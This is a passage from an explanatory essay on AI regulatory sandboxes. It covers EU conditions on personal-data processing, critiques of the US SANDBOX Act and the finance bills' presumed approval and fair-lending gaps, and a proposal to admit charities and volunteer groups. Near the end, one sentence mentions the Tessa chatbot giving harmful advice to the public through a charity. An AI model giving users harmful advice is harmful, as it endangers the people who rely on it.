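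That label is only the first condition. The developer must need the personal data to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, because anonymous or artificial data wouldn't be enough. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, monitor for serious risks to people's rights, and delete the data afterwards. It can't share personal data created in the sandbox with outsiders. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

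Most importantly, the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. A developer may train a system on a patient's old scan, but the training or testing must not change that patient's treatment or insurance. This limit makes the exemption much less dangerous than one that lets an AI act on a patient. It doesn't protect later patients from a bad system, so the finished product still has to meet the ordinary rules.

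These conditions are based on reasoning about how companies might misuse data, not on measured results. They show that a government can accept a public-benefit argument without relying on it being true. A developer that falsely claimed to serve the public interest would gain less than under a looser exemption, because access to the data would still be restricted and it could not be used for decisions about the people it describes.

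### Presumed approval and fair lending

The strongest opposition to the American finance bills comes from Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of civil rights, consumer and labour groups. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, joined the coalition's letter against H.R. 4801 along with 64 other groups. In August 2026 the coalition published *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026), a detailed critique of the amended House bill and the Senate plan.

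One objection is that the bills favour approval. An agency would have to approve an application if it was "more likely than not" to meet the requirements, so an official who saw a 45% chance that a lending product didn't meet them would have to let it proceed. Under the 2025 Senate version, an application would also have been approved automatically if the agency hadn't decided after 240 days. Under the SANDBOX Act, the science director would presume that an agency doesn't object if it misses a 90-day deadline, which it can extend once by 30 days. The director could also overturn an agency's refusal on appeal.

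Supporters argue that companies need a predictable process. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* quotes Cruz saying that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe" within guardrails for safety and accountability. In an endorsement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, the chip designer Arm said that a clear waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation.

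Delay harms users, so a deadline for the agency's decision is reasonable. But automatic approval is a poor penalty for missing it, because an understaffed agency's mistake can then harm the product's users. A court could instead order the agency to decide, or the agency could have to explain the delay to Congress.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* also cites Utah's sandboxes and the more than 50 countries that have financial ones in support of Cruz's proposal. The number of countries shows that sandboxes are popular with governments, but it is little evidence of their safety, since evaluators have rarely measured what happened to the customers.

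Woodall's other main objection is that the finance bills don't require AI products to comply with fair lending law. The objection applies less to the 2025 text, under which a company would ask for relief from a regulation, not from the underlying law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would remain in force, although an agency could agree to change how it enforced the act's detailed rules. Woodall reads the 2026 versions as allowing relief from laws as well as regulations. Either way, a rejected credit applicant would probably have to sue without a regulator's help and without seeing how the model had treated anyone else.

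Agencies would keep the power to act against fraud and unsafe practices. Woodall replies that they might not find out about these in time if the agreed alternative limited their supervision. An agency would have to go to court to stop an "immediate danger to consumers or investors". The amended House bill adds the power to order a company to stop, but only when the harm is already irreparable or impossible to mitigate. This restriction is a serious weakness for borrowers, who may lose a home or a job while the agency gathers proof.

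Regulators would have a meaningful way to impose conditions, contrary to what the critique suggests. The 2025 text lets an agency add any limits it chooses, and Woodall acknowledges a similar clause in the later versions. A cautious regulator could demand regular tests for discrimination, a cap on the number of borrowers and a way to opt out. The bills don't require it to do so, so borrowers' protection would depend on who ran the agency.

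The tests for public benefit are also loose. Under the 2025 text, a company had to explain how its project would serve the public interest, improve access to a financial product, or promote consumer protection. A lender could therefore meet this part of the test by promising wider access alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 Senate version, describes a stricter test that requires applicants to show they would maintain appropriate consumer protection.

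The SANDBOX Act has a similar gap in its definition of harm. Agencies would weigh the "risk of economic damage", which the bill defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A fire started by an AI-controlled heater would clearly count, but an unaffordable loan might not. Agencies would also weigh unfair or deceptive practices, which could cover a hidden fee, but perhaps not a fully disclosed loan that a poor borrower had little chance of repaying.

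### Opening sandboxes to non-commercial developers

Most sandboxes admit companies, but generative AI also lets charities, patient groups and small groups of volunteers build working products. A November 2026 paper by Bhargavi Ganesh, Jose Guridi and Thiago Moraes proposes admitting such groups. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), the researchers compared official documents from 16 sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions. Thirteen of the sandboxes included benefit to society in their entry criteria, but businesses were the largest group in every sandbox that published its participants. None of the 16 explicitly admitted individuals or informal groups.

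The researchers would select participants by the nature of the project instead of the type of organisation. They would also create different routes into a sandbox and help participants learn to manage risks during the test.

Limiting an exemption to non-profits could help vulnerable users. In Utah's legal sandbox, non-profits were the only providers that mainly served people on low incomes, so a programme that attracts mostly businesses may produce little evidence about those people. A tenants' group with no investors also has less reason to hide fees or rush to grow.

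An AI system built with good intentions can still be inaccurate, and Tessa's harmful advice reached the public through a charity. A volunteer group may also have no insurance, no staff to respond to an emergency at night and no money to compensate anyone harmed. Regulators could lend the group clinical or legal reviewers, cover it under a public insurance policy and keep its first test very small. If they instead relaxed the safety conditions because the developer was a charity, its users would face risks that a company's users didn't.
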